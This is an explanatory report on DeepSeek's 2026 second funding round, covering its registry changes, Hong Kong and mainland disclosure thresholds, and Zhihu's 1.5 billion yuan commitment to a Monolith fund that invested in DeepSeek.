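# What listed Chinese companies disclosed about their stakes in DeepSeek's second funding round

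## What was DeepSeek's second round, and how did its investors become known?

DeepSeek develops large language models in Hangzhou, China. Its operating company was established in July 2023, according to DoNews' *DeepSeek增资至约1992万*, a notice drawn from company records. DeepSeek became known abroad in early 2025, when its V3 and R1 models drew praise in Silicon Valley; *China's DeepSeek considers new fundraising after first round* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) calls it China's national AI champion. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, is 41 and still controls the company. The Hurun rich list of October 2026 put Liang's fortune at 280 billion yuan, the seventh largest in China, according to *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026).

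DeepSeek took no outside money until June 2026, when its first round raised about 51 billion yuan. A press report, 金融界's *知情人士证实DeepSeek备战科创板IPO，中信已入场尽调* (2026), gives the breakdown. Liang put in about 20 billion, the internet group Tencent about 10 billion, and the battery maker CATL with its affiliates about 5 billion. NetEase, JD.com and the investment firms Monolith and IDG Capital each put in about 3 billion, two smaller investment firms 1.5 billion each, and the state-backed National AI Industry Investment Fund about 0.98 billion. Matching ownership records surfaced on 15 July. 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) reported that a new partnership, Hangzhou Chengli, held about 8.52% of DeepSeek and the state fund about 0.28%. Tencent held a little over 33% of Chengli, which is consistent with its reported 10 billion yuan if the outside investors other than the state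 fund put in 30 billion in total.

### From the first talks to the registry entry

By then DeepSeek was already looking for more money. On 14 July, Reuters' *China's DeepSeek considers new fundraising after first round, FT reports* (2026) relayed the FT's report of talks with new investors. Several people close to the deal told the magazine Caijing that the company wanted 50 billion yuan and planned to sign in late August, according to 金融界. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly reopens talks on a RMB50 billion second funding round* (2026) gave the same target on 5 August.

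The fundraising goal rose twice, from 50 billion to about 100 billion yuan, because demand was unexpectedly strong, according to 刘 (2026) in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*, written for the financial news group Yicai. EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Financing Reaches 100 Billion Yuan After Fundraising Goal Rises* gives the intermediate goal as 80 billion. Reports that the round was complete appeared on 22 October.

The Information, an American technology news site, published the investor list on 30 October in *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, and 智东西's *DeepSeek千亿融资名单曝光* (2026) set out the details at length in Chinese. The round totalled 105.5 billion yuan from nearly 30 investors, including 10 billion each from Tencent and CATL. According to two unnamed sources, DeepSeek raised its target because the price in China of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan during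 the four months of fundraising, and because it wanted reserves in case an AI bubble burst. The price rise, about 27%, can only partly explain why the target doubled.

State-owned investors supplied about 27% of the second round, up from 2% of the first. By calculation, that is roughly 28.5 billion yuan, up from 1 billion. The state AI fund was the only state-owned investor in the first round. It put in about 1 billion yuan again in the second, and China Mobile, China Telecom, the investment bank CICC, the broker CITIC Securities and the insurer China Life also invested between 2 and 8 billion yuan each. Over both rounds, state-owned investors supplied about 19% of the money, compared with 42% from technology companies.

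All of this was still press reporting. The first public record came with a change in China's company registry, which lists companies' shareholders and capital. 川观新闻's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026) dates the change to 17 November. Reporters found it on 19 November. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026), published at 14:13 that day in the STAR Market Daily, a financial newspaper, gave the shareholders' names and percentages, and other outlets followed within the hour. Most of them read the registry through Qichacha or Tianyancha, commercial services that repackage its data. For *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026), IT之家 checked the official system and found the same capital figures.

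DeepSeek's registered capital, the nominal capital that fixes each owner's share, rose from 16.447 million to 19.919 million yuan. Of the new 3.471 million, the state AI fund took 32,237 yuan, and the rest went to Hangzhou Chengyan, a partnership that is the holding platform for the second round (which Chinese media also call Series B). In the table below, the shares after the change come from the registry. The shares before it are calculated by subtracting the new capital, and those for Chengli and the state AI fund match the July records.

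| Shareholder of DeepSeek | Before the second round | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Ningbo Cheng'en, a partnership | 60.19% | 49.7020% |
| Liang Wenfeng, directly | 31.01% | 25.6041% |
| Hangzhou Chengyan, the holding platform | none | 17.2650% |
| Hangzhou Chengli, the first-round partnership | 8.52% | 7.0364% |
| State AI fund | 0.28% | 0.3925% |

### How the ownership chain works

No listed company appears in that table. Tencent, China Mobile and the others hold their interests through one or more intermediaries, and the chain of ownership is easiest to follow upwards from DeepSeek.

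The first link is the holding platform, which owns 17.265% of DeepSeek. It is a limited partnership, in which a general partner makes the decisions and limited partners put in money and share in the proceeds but do not manage. The platform's general partner is Hangzhou Chengce, a small company in which Liang holds 99%. The 31 investors that joined in November are all limited partners, so Liang's company still makes the platform's decisions.

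Some of those 31 partners are operating companies or their subsidiaries. China Telecom invested under its own name, and Tencent invested through a Shanghai company called Hengxiu. In this report, a direct investor is a listed company that invested in this way, whether itself or through a subsidiary, an affiliate or a fund of its own. Other partners are funds run by outside investment firms such as Monolith. These funds are usually limited partnerships too, with the investment firm or an affiliate as general partner and the firm's clients as limited partners. A listed company among those clients is an indirect investor, and its chain has an extra link, running from the listed company to the fund, then the holding platform, then DeepSeek.

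According to 杨, some industrial companies that had won a place in the round still had to invest as limited partners of a fund. DeepSeek vetted the proposed limited partners and turned down one that several fund managers had wanted to bring in. Investors from the first round had priority for places in the second. At least one state-owned investor stayed out because its own rules did not allow it to invest through such a fund structure.

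To find what a company at the top of the chain owns of DeepSeek, multiply the percentages at each link. The result is its look-through stake. Tencent's subsidiary has 9.5653% of the platform, and the platform has 17.265% of DeepSeek:

0.095653 × 0.17265 ≈ 0.0165, or about 1.65% of DeepSeek from this round.

An extra link makes the look-through stake much smaller. If a hypothetical company supplied 2% of a fund, and the fund held 7% of the platform, the company's look-through stake would be 0.02 × 0.07 × 0.17265, or about 0.024%. The company would probably receive slightly less than that share, because fund managers normally charge fees and keep part of any profit.

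### Three kinds of evidence

DeepSeek published no terms for the round, so everything known about it comes from the registry, the press or investors' own filings.

The registry is the best source for who owns what proportion, but it does not show what anyone paid. If the press total is right, investors paid about 30,000 yuan for each yuan of DeepSeek's registered capital. The platform's own entry is even more misleading. 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (2026) reported that the platform's registered contributions went from 6,000 yuan to 3.439 billion. A reader could easily take the second figure for the amount raised, but it is only about a thirtieth of the reported amount. The platform took up 3,438,974 yuan of DeepSeek's registered capital. Its partners' contributions, less the 5,000 yuan that the general partner appears to have had in it from the start, come to 3,438,974,000 yuan, exactly a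 thousand times as much. The contributions therefore seem to be a convenient unit for dividing up the platform and don't indicate the price.

A second limit is that the list shows only direct partners, not the investors behind them. The Information named the memory-chip maker CXMT as an investor, but 杨 links none of the 31 partners to CXMT by name. If CXMT did invest, it probably did so through one of the funds. Searching each fund's own registry entry can reveal more names. Reporters who searched the entry for Monolith's fund found 13 listed companies.

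At first, the only figures for the amounts came from press reports citing unnamed sources. IT之家 cites a range of 100 to 105.5 billion yuan, which the Securities Times got from an informed source in the deal. Many other articles give 105.5 billion, but much of this coverage repeats the October reporting and adds little independent support.

The Information published its figures almost three weeks before reporters found the registry change, so the registry provides a better check on them. If everyone paid the same price, each investor's share of the new registered capital should equal its share of the money. Applied to a total of 105.5 billion yuan, the registry proportions give 10.0 billion for Tencent, 7.5 billion for Monolith and 3.5 billion for the investment firm Boyu, the same sums reported in October. The number of investors also fits. The 31 partners become 29 investors, or "nearly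 30", if we count CATL's three funds as one investor and CICC's two vehicles as another, and add the state AI fund.

The 27% state share also holds up, though it is slightly more debatable. The five state institutions named above, the state AI fund and a fund linked to the state-owned chipmaker SMIC together provided about 27% of the new capital. Without the SMIC-linked fund, the figure is just under 26%. Both figures count all money from state-linked funds as state money, though some of those funds may have private clients.

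So the October list very probably came from real deal documents, or from someone who had seen them. The test cannot confirm the total, because the proportions would match just as well if every sum were overstated by a tenth. DeepSeek had given no amount when Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* appeared on 20 November, and no confirmation had come to light by early December.

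The remaining source is filings, which listed companies publish through their stock exchange and must answer for if they are wrong. A filing covers only the company's own investment, and the company may know little beyond that. 杨 reports that participants in the round received rather little material about DeepSeek. But a filing can give an amount of money confirmed by a named company, which the registry lacks. If all the investors paid the same price, one reliable amount and the registry's proportions are enough to estimate what the whole round raised. Private partners such as the phone maker vivo do not publish filings, and listed companies do not have to report every investment.

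## When must a listed company disclose a stake in a private company?

In Hong Kong, Shanghai and Shenzhen, whether a listed company must disclose an investment depends mainly on the deal's size relative to the company, so an investment that requires a shareholder vote at one company can require no filing at another. Stricter rules apply when the company's insiders are involved, and even a small deal can require an announcement if the news is likely to move the share price.

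### Hong Kong's size tests

Chapter 14 of Hong Kong's Listing Rules classifies a deal by the highest of five percentage ratios. The assets ratio compares the total assets the listed company is buying with its own total assets, and the profits and revenue ratios do the same for profits and revenue. The consideration ratio divides the price by the listed company's market value, using the average closing share price over the five business days before the deal. The equity capital ratio applies only if the listed company issues new shares as payment.

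A buyer of a minority stake normally counts only its share of the target's assets, profits and revenue, so a buyer of 1% of DeepSeek would count 1% of each. The price of a stake in an expensive young company is usually much larger than the buyer's share of its assets or revenue, so the consideration ratio tends to determine whether the buyer must disclose the deal.

According to *Responsibilities of HKEX Listco Directors*, a guide by the law firm Charltons, a purchase at 5% or more but below 25% is a discloseable transaction, which the company must announce. A purchase at 25% or more but below 100% is a major transaction, and one at 100% or more is a very substantial acquisition. A cash purchase below 5% needs no announcement under Chapter 14.

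Under the rules of the exchange operator, HKEX, the announcement must identify the other party and describe the business the company is investing in. It must also give the date, the total price, how the parties arrived at that price and any restriction on reselling the securities. Where relevant, it must include the value of the assets and the net profit they earned in each of the last two financial years. A company listed in Hong Kong that spent 5% or more of its own market value on DeepSeek shares would have had to publish much of what DeepSeek kept private.

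A major transaction also needs a majority of the votes at a shareholders' meeting. Any shareholder with a material interest in the deal must abstain. If no shareholder has to abstain, the company can instead get written approval from one shareholder, or a closely allied group of shareholders, holding more than half the votes. Companies cannot use written approval in place of a meeting for very substantial acquisitions.

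Before the meeting, shareholders receive a circular explaining how the deal would affect the company's earnings, assets and liabilities, and whether the company would still have enough working capital. When the company is buying a business, the circular normally includes an accountants' report on that business, though the exchange may relax this requirement if the target will not become a subsidiary. If the directors learn something material after sending the circular, they must tell shareholders at least 10 business days before the meeting, postponing it if necessary.

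When a listed company invests indirectly, as a limited partner in an outside manager's fund, the Chapter 14 test applies to its commitment to the fund. If the fund later buys DeepSeek shares, that purchase does not normally require a second test, because the buyer is the fund, unless the fund is a subsidiary of the listed company. The most detailed filing can therefore come out before anyone knows what the fund will buy.

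### Tencent's 10 billion yuan and Zhihu's 1.5 billion

The results were very different for Tencent and Zhihu, which runs a Chinese question-and-answer site. Tencent invested 10 billion yuan in the second round, according to press reports. Zhihu's *Major Transaction Subscription of the Fund* (2026), a filing dated 6 September, disclosed a commitment of 1.5 billion yuan to a fund run by Monolith. The fund was a blind pool, meaning investors committed money before the manager had chosen any investments, so not all of the 1.5 billion yuan would necessarily go to DeepSeek.

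Tencent's annual report for 2024 gave total assets of about 1.78 trillion yuan. Measured against that:

10 billion ÷ 1,780 billion ≈ 0.56%

This overstates the assets ratio, because the rule uses Tencent's share of DeepSeek's assets rather than the price Tencent paid. Even with the full price, the ratio would reach 5% only if Tencent's total assets fell by almost nine-tenths, to 200 billion yuan. The consideration ratio is also below 5%, since Tencent's market value is in the trillions of yuan. The exchange can treat related deals within 12 months as one, which might add the 10 billion yuan that Tencent reportedly invested in the first round. The combined 20 billion would still be about 1.1% of Tencent's total assets. On these figures, Chapter 14 did not require Tencent to announce anything.

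Zhihu's highest ratio was above 25% but below 100%, according to its filing, so it needed an announcement, a circular and a vote. The filing doesn't give the exact figure or name the ratio. The fund had not invested in anything yet and had no profits or revenue to compare, so the denominator must have been either Zhihu's total assets or its market value. For the 1.5 billion yuan investment to fall within that range, the denominator had to be between 1.5 and 6 billion yuan. It was probably market value, which for much of 2024 and 2025 was less than the cash Zhihu held, and therefore less than its total assets.

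If Tencent had invested 1.5 billion and Zhihu 10 billion, rather than the other way round, Tencent's investment would have been about 0.08% of its assets, and Zhihu's more than 166% of the deciding figure.

Disclosure under these rules depends more on an investment's size relative to the investor than on its importance. The size tests did not require Tencent to disclose its investment, though it was one of the largest in the round. Small companies that make large investments for their size tend to disclose the most. If a company worth 5 billion yuan puts 200 million yuan into a fund, its consideration ratio is 4%, which is below the first threshold, so the size tests don't require it to disclose the investment either.

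### When insiders are involved

The thresholds are much lower for deals that could benefit a company's own insiders. HKEX's *Connected Transactions* (Chapter 14A of the Listing Rules) applies to directors, chief executives and substantial shareholders of the company or its subsidiaries, and to their close relatives and companies in which they hold large stakes. The table compares a cash purchase from an unconnected party with one that counts as a connected transaction. It assumes normal commercial terms and omits the exemptions for very small sums and for people connected only to a subsidiary.

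| Highest ratio | Ordinary purchase | Connected transaction |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | No filing | No filing |
| 0.1% to below 5% | No filing | Announcement |
| 5% to below 25% | Announcement | Announcement, circular and vote |
| 25% or more | Announcement, circular and vote | Announcement, circular and vote |

The first threshold for a connected transaction is 0.1%, a fiftieth of the usual one. A 10 billion yuan investment would exceed it even for Tencent, because 10 billion is more than 0.1% of any market value below 10 trillion yuan. If Tencent had made the same investment through a partnership set up with one of its directors, it would very probably have had to announce the deal. At 5%, an independent financial adviser must also give an opinion, and shareholders with a material interest cannot vote.

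A joint investment counts as a connected transaction only in some cases. One is when the listed company sets up a partnership with a connected person. Another is when it buys shares from an outsider and a director, chief executive or controlling shareholder of the listed company is a substantial shareholder of the target, which generally means holding at least 10%. This second rule does not apply if a director has only a small personal stake in the target. The distinction matters for CATL, whose chairman invested alongside the company.

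HKEX does not normally treat a Chinese government body as a connected person, which somewhat eases the rules for state-owned investors. It is less clear whether this covers a commercially run state fund. A company can also ask the exchange to disregard a size ratio that gives an anomalous result and accept another measure of size instead.

### Inside information and voluntary announcements

A company may have to disclose a deal even if it falls below every threshold. Since January 2013, Part XIVA of Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Ordinance has required listed companies to disclose inside information. The Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) enforces this duty, which is separate from the Listing Rules.

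The SFC's *Guidelines on Disclosure of Inside Information* (2012) break the definition of inside information into three parts. The information must be specific, not generally known to the people likely to trade the company's shares, and likely to materially affect the share price if they knew it. The company must publish it as soon as reasonably practicable, unless one of the law's exceptions, known as safe harbours, allows it to wait.

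Under the law, whether a company must disclose a stake depends on the likely effect on its share price, and no set percentage triggers disclosure. The SFC lists buying an equity interest among the events that a company should assess, and says the answer depends on factors including the company's size, its business and market sentiment about it. A 10 billion yuan investment is unlikely to move Tencent's share price much, but a small company's shares might jump on news of a DeepSeek stake worth only 2% or 3% of its assets.

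Press coverage does not remove the duty either. The SFC warns companies not to assume that media reports have made a fact generally known, especially if the reports are incomplete or traders may take them for speculation. The Information's investor list of 30 October would therefore not, by itself, have excused a company with a price-sensitive stake from disclosing it.

Companies also publish filings that no specific listing rule requires, often under the heading "voluntary announcement". The heading reflects only the company's own view of its obligations. The SFC's *Disclosure of Inside Information*, a set of questions and answers last updated in December 2014, tells companies not to use the heading, but they have continued to do so. It doesn't help investors understand why the news matters, and it may put the company in breach of its duty to disclose accurately and completely if the filing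 contains inside information. Because Chapter 14 does not prescribe the contents of such a filing, the company can leave out the price or the percentage, provided the omission does not make the filing misleading.

### Shanghai and Shenzhen

The mainland exchanges also look first at the size of a purchase relative to the buyer. Under the main-board listing rules in force in 2025, a company had to announce a purchase that reached 10% on any of several measures. For a cash investment, the relevant measure is usually the price as a share of the company's latest audited net assets, and the price must also be above 10 million yuan. If those figures reached 50% and 50 million yuan, shareholders had to vote on the purchase. Shanghai's STAR Market, which lists many technology companies, compares the price with the company's market value instead.

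As in Hong Kong, the thresholds are much lower for related parties, the mainland term for insiders and their companies. A listed company had to announce a deal with a related company if the deal exceeded 3 million yuan and 0.5% of net assets, and put it to a vote if it exceeded 30 million yuan and 5%. Deals with a related individual required an announcement from 300,000 yuan. Investing jointly with a related party counts as a related-party deal, even when both are buying from an outsider.

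The lower threshold for investing alongside a related party can require even a very large company to disclose its investment. For example, a company with net assets of 300 billion yuan that invests 5 billion, or about 1.7%, would not have to disclose the investment based on size alone, because the threshold is 10% of net assets, or 30 billion. If a company controlled by its chairman invests alongside it, the threshold drops to 1.5 billion, and it must disclose the investment.

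The Shenzhen exchange's guideline on transactions also requires a company that invests alongside a professional investment firm to announce the investment, whatever the amount. A company that puts a few tens of millions of yuan into a venture fund may therefore have to name the fund and its manager and state its own contribution. This rule explains better than the size thresholds why some very small interests become public.

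Sharp moves in its share price can also force a company to make a statement. On the main boards, this happens when the price's three-day rise or fall differs from the market's by a total of 20%. The threshold is 30% on the STAR Market and on ChiNext (Shenzhen's board for growth companies). The company must then check for undisclosed material news, including with its controlling shareholder, and publish a notice on abnormal trading. A rumour about DeepSeek can therefore lead to a filing by a company whose stake is far too small to require one, or that has no stake at all.

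Article 84 of China's Securities Law lets mainland companies volunteer information if it is relevant to investors' decisions, does not mislead them and does not conflict with required disclosures. The securities regulator's rules also require voluntary disclosure to be fair and consistent, and bar companies from using it to influence their share price improperly. A company therefore cannot brief favoured investors first, or announce a rise in the value of an AI investment and then keep quiet about a comparable fall. The exchanges apply similar limits to the online platforms where companies answer investors' questions, and object to answers that play up a link to a fashionable theme.

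### Companies listed in more than one place

Zhihu's shares also trade in New York. A foreign company uses Form 6-K to give the US Securities and Exchange Commission material information that it has published, or had to publish, under its home country's law or through a foreign exchange. The United States does not add its own size test for the company's investments. Zhihu's Form 6-K filings therefore mostly repeat its Hong Kong announcements. Its Hong Kong listing is a primary one, so Chapter 14 applies to it in full, whereas companies with only a secondary listing there are largely exempt from that chapter.

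Similarly, a company listed both in Hong Kong and elsewhere must release in Hong Kong, at the same time, everything it releases to the other exchange, as the SFC points out. If a company is listed in Shenzhen and Hong Kong, a related-party notice required by Shenzhen will therefore appear in Hong Kong too, even if the deal is far below every Hong Kong threshold. It usually appears as an "overseas regulatory announcement", which may be in Chinese only unless it contains inside information.

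## What did Zhihu disclose, and in what order?

Zhihu disclosed the size of its investment eleven weeks before it told shareholders that the money had gone into DeepSeek. On 6 September 2026 it published the sum and the main terms of its investment in a fund, but did not name any company the fund would invest in. A circular to shareholders followed on 24 September and a second announcement on 21 October. Zhihu first named DeepSeek in a voluntary announcement on 23 November, which did not state the sum.

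### A commitment with no named target

On Friday 4 September, after the Hong Kong market closed, a wholly owned subsidiary of Zhihu agreed to put 1.5 billion yuan in cash into a fund called the Tianjin Lisi Xingshen Equity Investment Partnership. Zhihu announced the agreement that Sunday and said the money would come from the group's own resources. The deal was a major transaction under Hong Kong's size tests, so it depended on a shareholder vote.

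The fund belongs to Monolith, which had already put about 3 billion yuan into DeepSeek's first round, according to press reports. Zhihu's filing does not mention that investment. It describes the fund's manager as Monolith's arm for yuan funds, with between 5 and 10 billion yuan under management. Cao Xi ultimately owns about 99% of both the manager and the fund's general partner, and Zhihu's directors said both were independent of Zhihu.

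The fund had existed as a legal entity since May 2026, with Cao as its only limited partner. Monolith expected 20 to 30 institutional and industrial investors to join, and Zhihu expected to hold no more than 30% of the fund. Zhihu gave no target size, but its own figures imply a minimum:

1.5 billion ÷ 0.30 = 5 billion yuan

A single new fund would therefore be at least half the size of everything the manager already ran.

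Zhihu called the fund a blind pool whose investment targets "have not yet been determined". Monolith would look for young and mid-stage private companies in AI and related technology that had strong links to mainland China. Foundation models, the large general-purpose kind that DeepSeek builds, came first in the directors' list of the fund's interests, ahead of AI infrastructure, robotics and applications. The directors argued that buying into private AI companies takes research and contacts, that some opportunities are limited, and that well-connected managers may have an advantage in finding them.

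### The fund's terms

The fund lasts seven years from its first closing, the date when it first admits investors, and the general partner can extend that twice, by a year each time. It can make new investments only in the first four years. If the first closing came soon after the October vote, Zhihu may have to wait until late 2033 for the fund to wind up, or until late 2035 with both extensions.

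Zhihu has no part in running the fund or choosing its investments. It receives an operating report every half-year and audited accounts every year. The general partner can demand the promised money on three business days' notice, which would help if the fund had to pay for a deal quickly.

Each limited partner pays a "mid-single digit percentage" of its paid-up contribution as a management fee over the fund's term. This most likely means one total charge for the whole term, because 5% every year for seven years would take 35% of the money, which few institutions would accept. At a total of 5%, Zhihu would pay 75 million yuan. That would be low compared with a conventional fee of 2% a year, which would come to 14% over the same period. The manager can waive the fee.

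When the fund distributes money, each limited partner first gets back what it paid in, then receives "a substantial portion" of the remainder, and the general partner takes the rest. Suppose Zhihu's part of the proceeds is 2.5 billion yuan and the general partner's cut is 20%, a common rate in private funds. Zhihu would recover its 1.5 billion yuan and receive 0.8 billion of the remaining 1 billion, and the general partner would keep 0.2 billion. Zhihu did not publish the actual split or the exact fee. In its summary of the terms, it also mentions no minimum return that investors must earn before the general partner shares in the profit, a protection that many funds offer.

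### The circular and the vote

Zhihu had promised to send the circular, containing further details of the investment and a notice of the shareholders' meeting, by 30 September. It did so on 24 September, according to 凤凰网's *知乎通过基金间接投资DeepSeek，持股比例为低个位数* (2026), which reports on the November filing and also gives the date of the October announcement.

The announcement of 21 October almost certainly gave the result of the vote. Hong Kong companies must publish the result of a shareholders' meeting by the next business day, and in November Zhihu referred to only two announcements and one circular about the fund. If the October announcement had covered something else, Zhihu should have referred to another one giving the result. The vote must have passed, since the agreement required shareholders' approval and the registry now lists Zhihu's subsidiary as a partner in the fund.

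Press coverage of the deal gives no vote counts, but Zhihu's share structure shows how hard it would have been for ordinary shareholders to block the investment. Zhihu (知乎) has two classes of shares. Its buyback return of 20 October, *翌日披露报表* (2026), lists 244.8 million class A shares, which carry one vote each. Its monthly return for June, *截至二零二六年六月三十日止月份之股份发行人的证券变动月报表* (2026), lists another 15.2 million class B shares at the end of that month. Zhihu's founder and chief executive, Zhou Yuan, holds all the class B shares, according to etnet's shareholder list (2026).

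Class B shares carry ten votes each, except on a few reserved matters such as appointing auditors or changing the company's constitution. 知乎's *根据经修订及重述之2022年股份激励计划授出受限制股份单位* (2026), a filing about staff share awards, lists those matters, and investing in a fund is not among them. Zhou's class B shares therefore carried 152.3 million of about 397.1 million votes, or 38%. The companies through which Zhou holds them also held 21.6 million class A shares in April, bringing the total to about 174 million votes, or 44%.

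A proposal of this kind passes with a simple majority of the votes cast. By this calculation, Zhou alone could have passed it unless more than 78% of all the other votes were against it. Tencent held 15.17% of the class A shares, which gave it nearly 10% of the votes. If Tencent and Zhou both supported the investment, nobody else could have stopped it.

### The November announcement

On the evening of 23 November, Zhihu announced that the Tianjin fund had invested in DeepSeek through an intermediate vehicle and held a "low single-digit" percentage of it. Zhihu said its own interest in the fund was below 30%. In almost the same words as in September, the board said the purchase fitted Zhihu's strategy of using funds to reach good AI companies and learn about their technology and business models.

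TechNode's *Zhihu discloses indirect investment in DeepSeek through fund* (2026) noted that Zhihu disclosed neither the amount it had invested nor its effective ownership of DeepSeek. The low single-digit percentage is the whole fund's stake, not Zhihu's own. On the November figures alone, Zhihu's stake could be almost anything up to about 0.9% (30% of 3%).

The September filing and the registry supply the missing figures. Zhihu had committed 1.5 billion yuan. Its subsidiary, Beijing Zhizhe Tansuo, holds 19.95% of the fund and is the largest limited partner, according to 中金在线's *账上资金42亿，知乎斥15亿间接投资DeepSeek* (2026), which took the percentage from Tianyancha. 大河财立方's *知乎间接投资DeepSeek* (2026) gives the fund's registered capital as 7.52 billion yuan. These figures agree:

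1.5 billion ÷ 7.52 billion ≈ 19.95%

So Zhihu took up its full commitment. The match also suggests that the fund's registered capital reflects money investors actually promised, unlike the registered contributions to DeepSeek's holding platform.

The fund owns 7.174% of the holding platform, which owns 17.265% of DeepSeek, so the fund indirectly owns about 1.24% of DeepSeek. This fits Zhihu's description. Zhihu's look-through stake is about a fifth of the fund's, or 0.25%. Zhihu must have known its exact share of the fund. "Below 30%" was accurate, but shareholders learned nothing from it that they had not already learned in September.

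As of 25 November, the blind pool's only investment was the holding platform, according to 中金在线. Monolith invested 7.5 billion yuan in the second round, according to the press list of 30 October, which is all but about 20 million yuan of the fund's capital. A 5% management fee on the whole fund would be around 376 million yuan, so Monolith may have waived the fee for some investors or arranged to collect it later. Unless the fund raises more money, it has little left to invest in the rest of its four-year investment period, and Zhihu's 1.5 billion yuan investment depends almost entirely on DeepSeek.

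### What could shareholders have known when they voted?

The table gives the documented sequence and the kind of evidence for each date.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| May | Monolith's fund comes into existence as a legal entity | Filing |
| 14 July to 5 August | Media report DeepSeek's talks on a second round | Press |
| August | The holding platform comes into existence | Registry |
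| 31 August | Zhihu sets up the subsidiary that will invest | Registry |
| 4 September | The subsidiary signs the agreement with Monolith | Filing |
| 6 September | Zhihu announces the commitment | Filing |
| 24 September | Zhihu sends out the circular | Filing |
| 21 October | Zhihu makes its second announcement, almost certainly the vote result | Filing; content inferred |
| 22 October | Media report that DeepSeek's round is complete | Press |
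| 30 October | The Information publishes the investor list, including Monolith | Press |
| 17 November | DeepSeek's new capital enters the registry | Registry |
| 23 November | Zhihu names DeepSeek | Filing |

If the October announcement gave the result of the vote, shareholders voted no later than the day before the first reports that the round was complete. They knew the manager, the size of the commitment and the outline of the terms. An attentive shareholder might have guessed that the money was meant for DeepSeek, since the press had covered its fundraising all summer and Monolith was an existing investor. But they could not have known what price the fund would pay, or that nearly all of its money would go into one company. The registry would not have helped, because the entry for the holding platform, which had existed since August, showed none of the 31 new investors until November.

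Tencent already owned part of DeepSeek and was about to invest again, so it probably knew far more about the company than other Zhihu shareholders did. But it may not have known what Monolith's fund would buy.

It is harder to judge whether Zhihu's management knew, but several facts suggest that DeepSeek was at least the likely target in early September. Zhihu created its investing subsidiary on 31 August, around when DeepSeek had planned to sign with investors, and signed the agreement four days later. It had made no large outside investment in 2024 or 2025. Its only publicly known direct investment in an AI company was in ModelBest in 2023, when it led a round worth tens of millions of yuan. A first commitment of 1.5 billion yuan to a fund with no particular investment planned would have been a big change for Zhihu. The STAR Market Daily also reported that DeepSeek vetted the limited partners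 of funds in the round. If DeepSeek vetted Zhihu, Zhihu probably learned where the money was going before the fund invested it, though perhaps not before 6 September.

Most of this could be innocent. Monolith created the fund's legal entity in May, before DeepSeek's first round had closed, so the entity may have had nothing to do with the second round. Fund managers also often raise money while still competing for a deal. If DeepSeek had not yet given Monolith a place in the round, Zhihu could truthfully write that the fund had no settled targets, even if everyone involved hoped it would invest in DeepSeek. Zhihu's directors were responsible for the accuracy of that statement, so they had a strong reason not to make it if they knew it was false.

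Zhihu also had to disclose any material news at least ten business days before the meeting. For a vote on about 21 October, that deadline fell in the first week of the month. If Monolith had told Zhihu in mid-October that nearly all the fund's money would go into DeepSeek, Zhihu would probably have had to postpone the vote. Monolith may have kept the news to itself until the deal closed. According to 中金在线, when a reporter phoned the fund about Zhihu's investment, it declined to answer for the time being.

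### The cost, and management's defence

At the end of September, Zhihu had 4.24 billion yuan in cash, deposits and short-term investments. That balance still included the 1.5 billion yuan for the fund, which could not have called the money by then because Zhihu could join only after the shareholders approved. Paying the 1.5 billion would use 35% of the balance and leave about 2.74 billion, before any other spending since September.

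Zhihu published its third-quarter results on 24 November, the day after it named DeepSeek. Revenue was 659 million yuan, almost the same as a year earlier, and the adjusted net loss was 30.8 million. In 2025 Zhihu had made an adjusted profit of 37.9 million yuan, its first in five years, on revenue of 2.749 billion. But revenue from its largest business, paid memberships, fell 12.7% that year, and the average number of monthly subscribers dropped from 15 million to 13.5 million.

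The investment does not put Zhihu at risk of running out of money. At the third quarter's rate of loss, 2.74 billion yuan would last more than twenty years. But Zhihu gives up other uses of the money it invests. If its deposits earned 2% a year, a rate chosen only for illustration, 1.5 billion yuan would bring in 30 million annually, most of the adjusted profit for 2025. A stake in DeepSeek held through a fund may pay nothing for years.

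On the results call that evening, Zhou was asked whether the investment would affect the core business and the cash reserves. He replied that Zhihu had taken its reserves and future needs into account and expected no material harm to its operations, much as the directors had written in September. *知乎CEO回应间接投资DeepSeek* (杨, 2026) quotes Zhou as promising not to sacrifice the core business, financial soundness or shareholders' long-term interests for strategic investments, and to continue buying back shares. The question itself is the clearest sign of unease, since press accounts of the call do not quote any analyst or shareholder attacking the deal.

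Zhou also called the investment a long-term strategic decision that followed thorough research and careful assessment. This may conflict with the September filing, in which Zhihu left the choice of companies entirely to Monolith. If Zhou meant the decision to buy into DeepSeek, then Zhihu had studied DeepSeek before committing its money. But Zhou was talking about the 1.5 billion yuan investment as a whole and may have meant only the decision to join Monolith's fund, so the quotation doesn't establish what management knew about DeepSeek at the time.

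### How did the shares react?

New York traders could respond first. Zhihu's American depositary shares, each representing three class A shares, closed on 23 November at $2.35, up about 15.76%, according to 金融界's *知乎宣布间接投资DeepSeek，股价应声大涨10%* (2026). 格隆汇's *港股异动丨知乎大涨超12%，间接持股DeepSeek* (2026) reported that the Hong Kong shares rose more than 12% the next day, to HK$6.11. Three Hong Kong shares at that price cost about $2.35, so the Hong Kong price was catching up with the New York price. Both rises came before Zhihu published its results, so the DeepSeek announcement is the most likely cause.

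Even after the November jump, Zhihu's Hong Kong shares and New York depositary shares were about a third below their 16 October prices. The Hong Kong shares had stood at HK$9.0 that day, and Zhihu had bought back depositary shares at $3.4443 each. 格隆汇 attributed the jump to the market repricing Zhihu's AI assets and no longer seeing the company as an old-fashioned text community, but the longer price record gives that explanation less support.

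The rise in New York added about $28 million, or just under 200 million yuan, to Zhihu's market value. Investors already knew about the 1.5 billion yuan commitment, so the only new information in November was where the money had gone. Still, a rise of this size suggests that traders found the news important. Because companies have a duty to disclose inside information, that makes it harder to regard the announcement as purely voluntary.

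At $2.35 per depositary share, Zhihu's market value was roughly 1.3 to 1.4 billion yuan, about a third of the cash it held at the end of September. Its commitment to the fund exceeded 100% of that market value, so at that price Hong Kong's rules would have classed the commitment as a very substantial acquisition.

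## Which listed companies invested directly, and what did they say?

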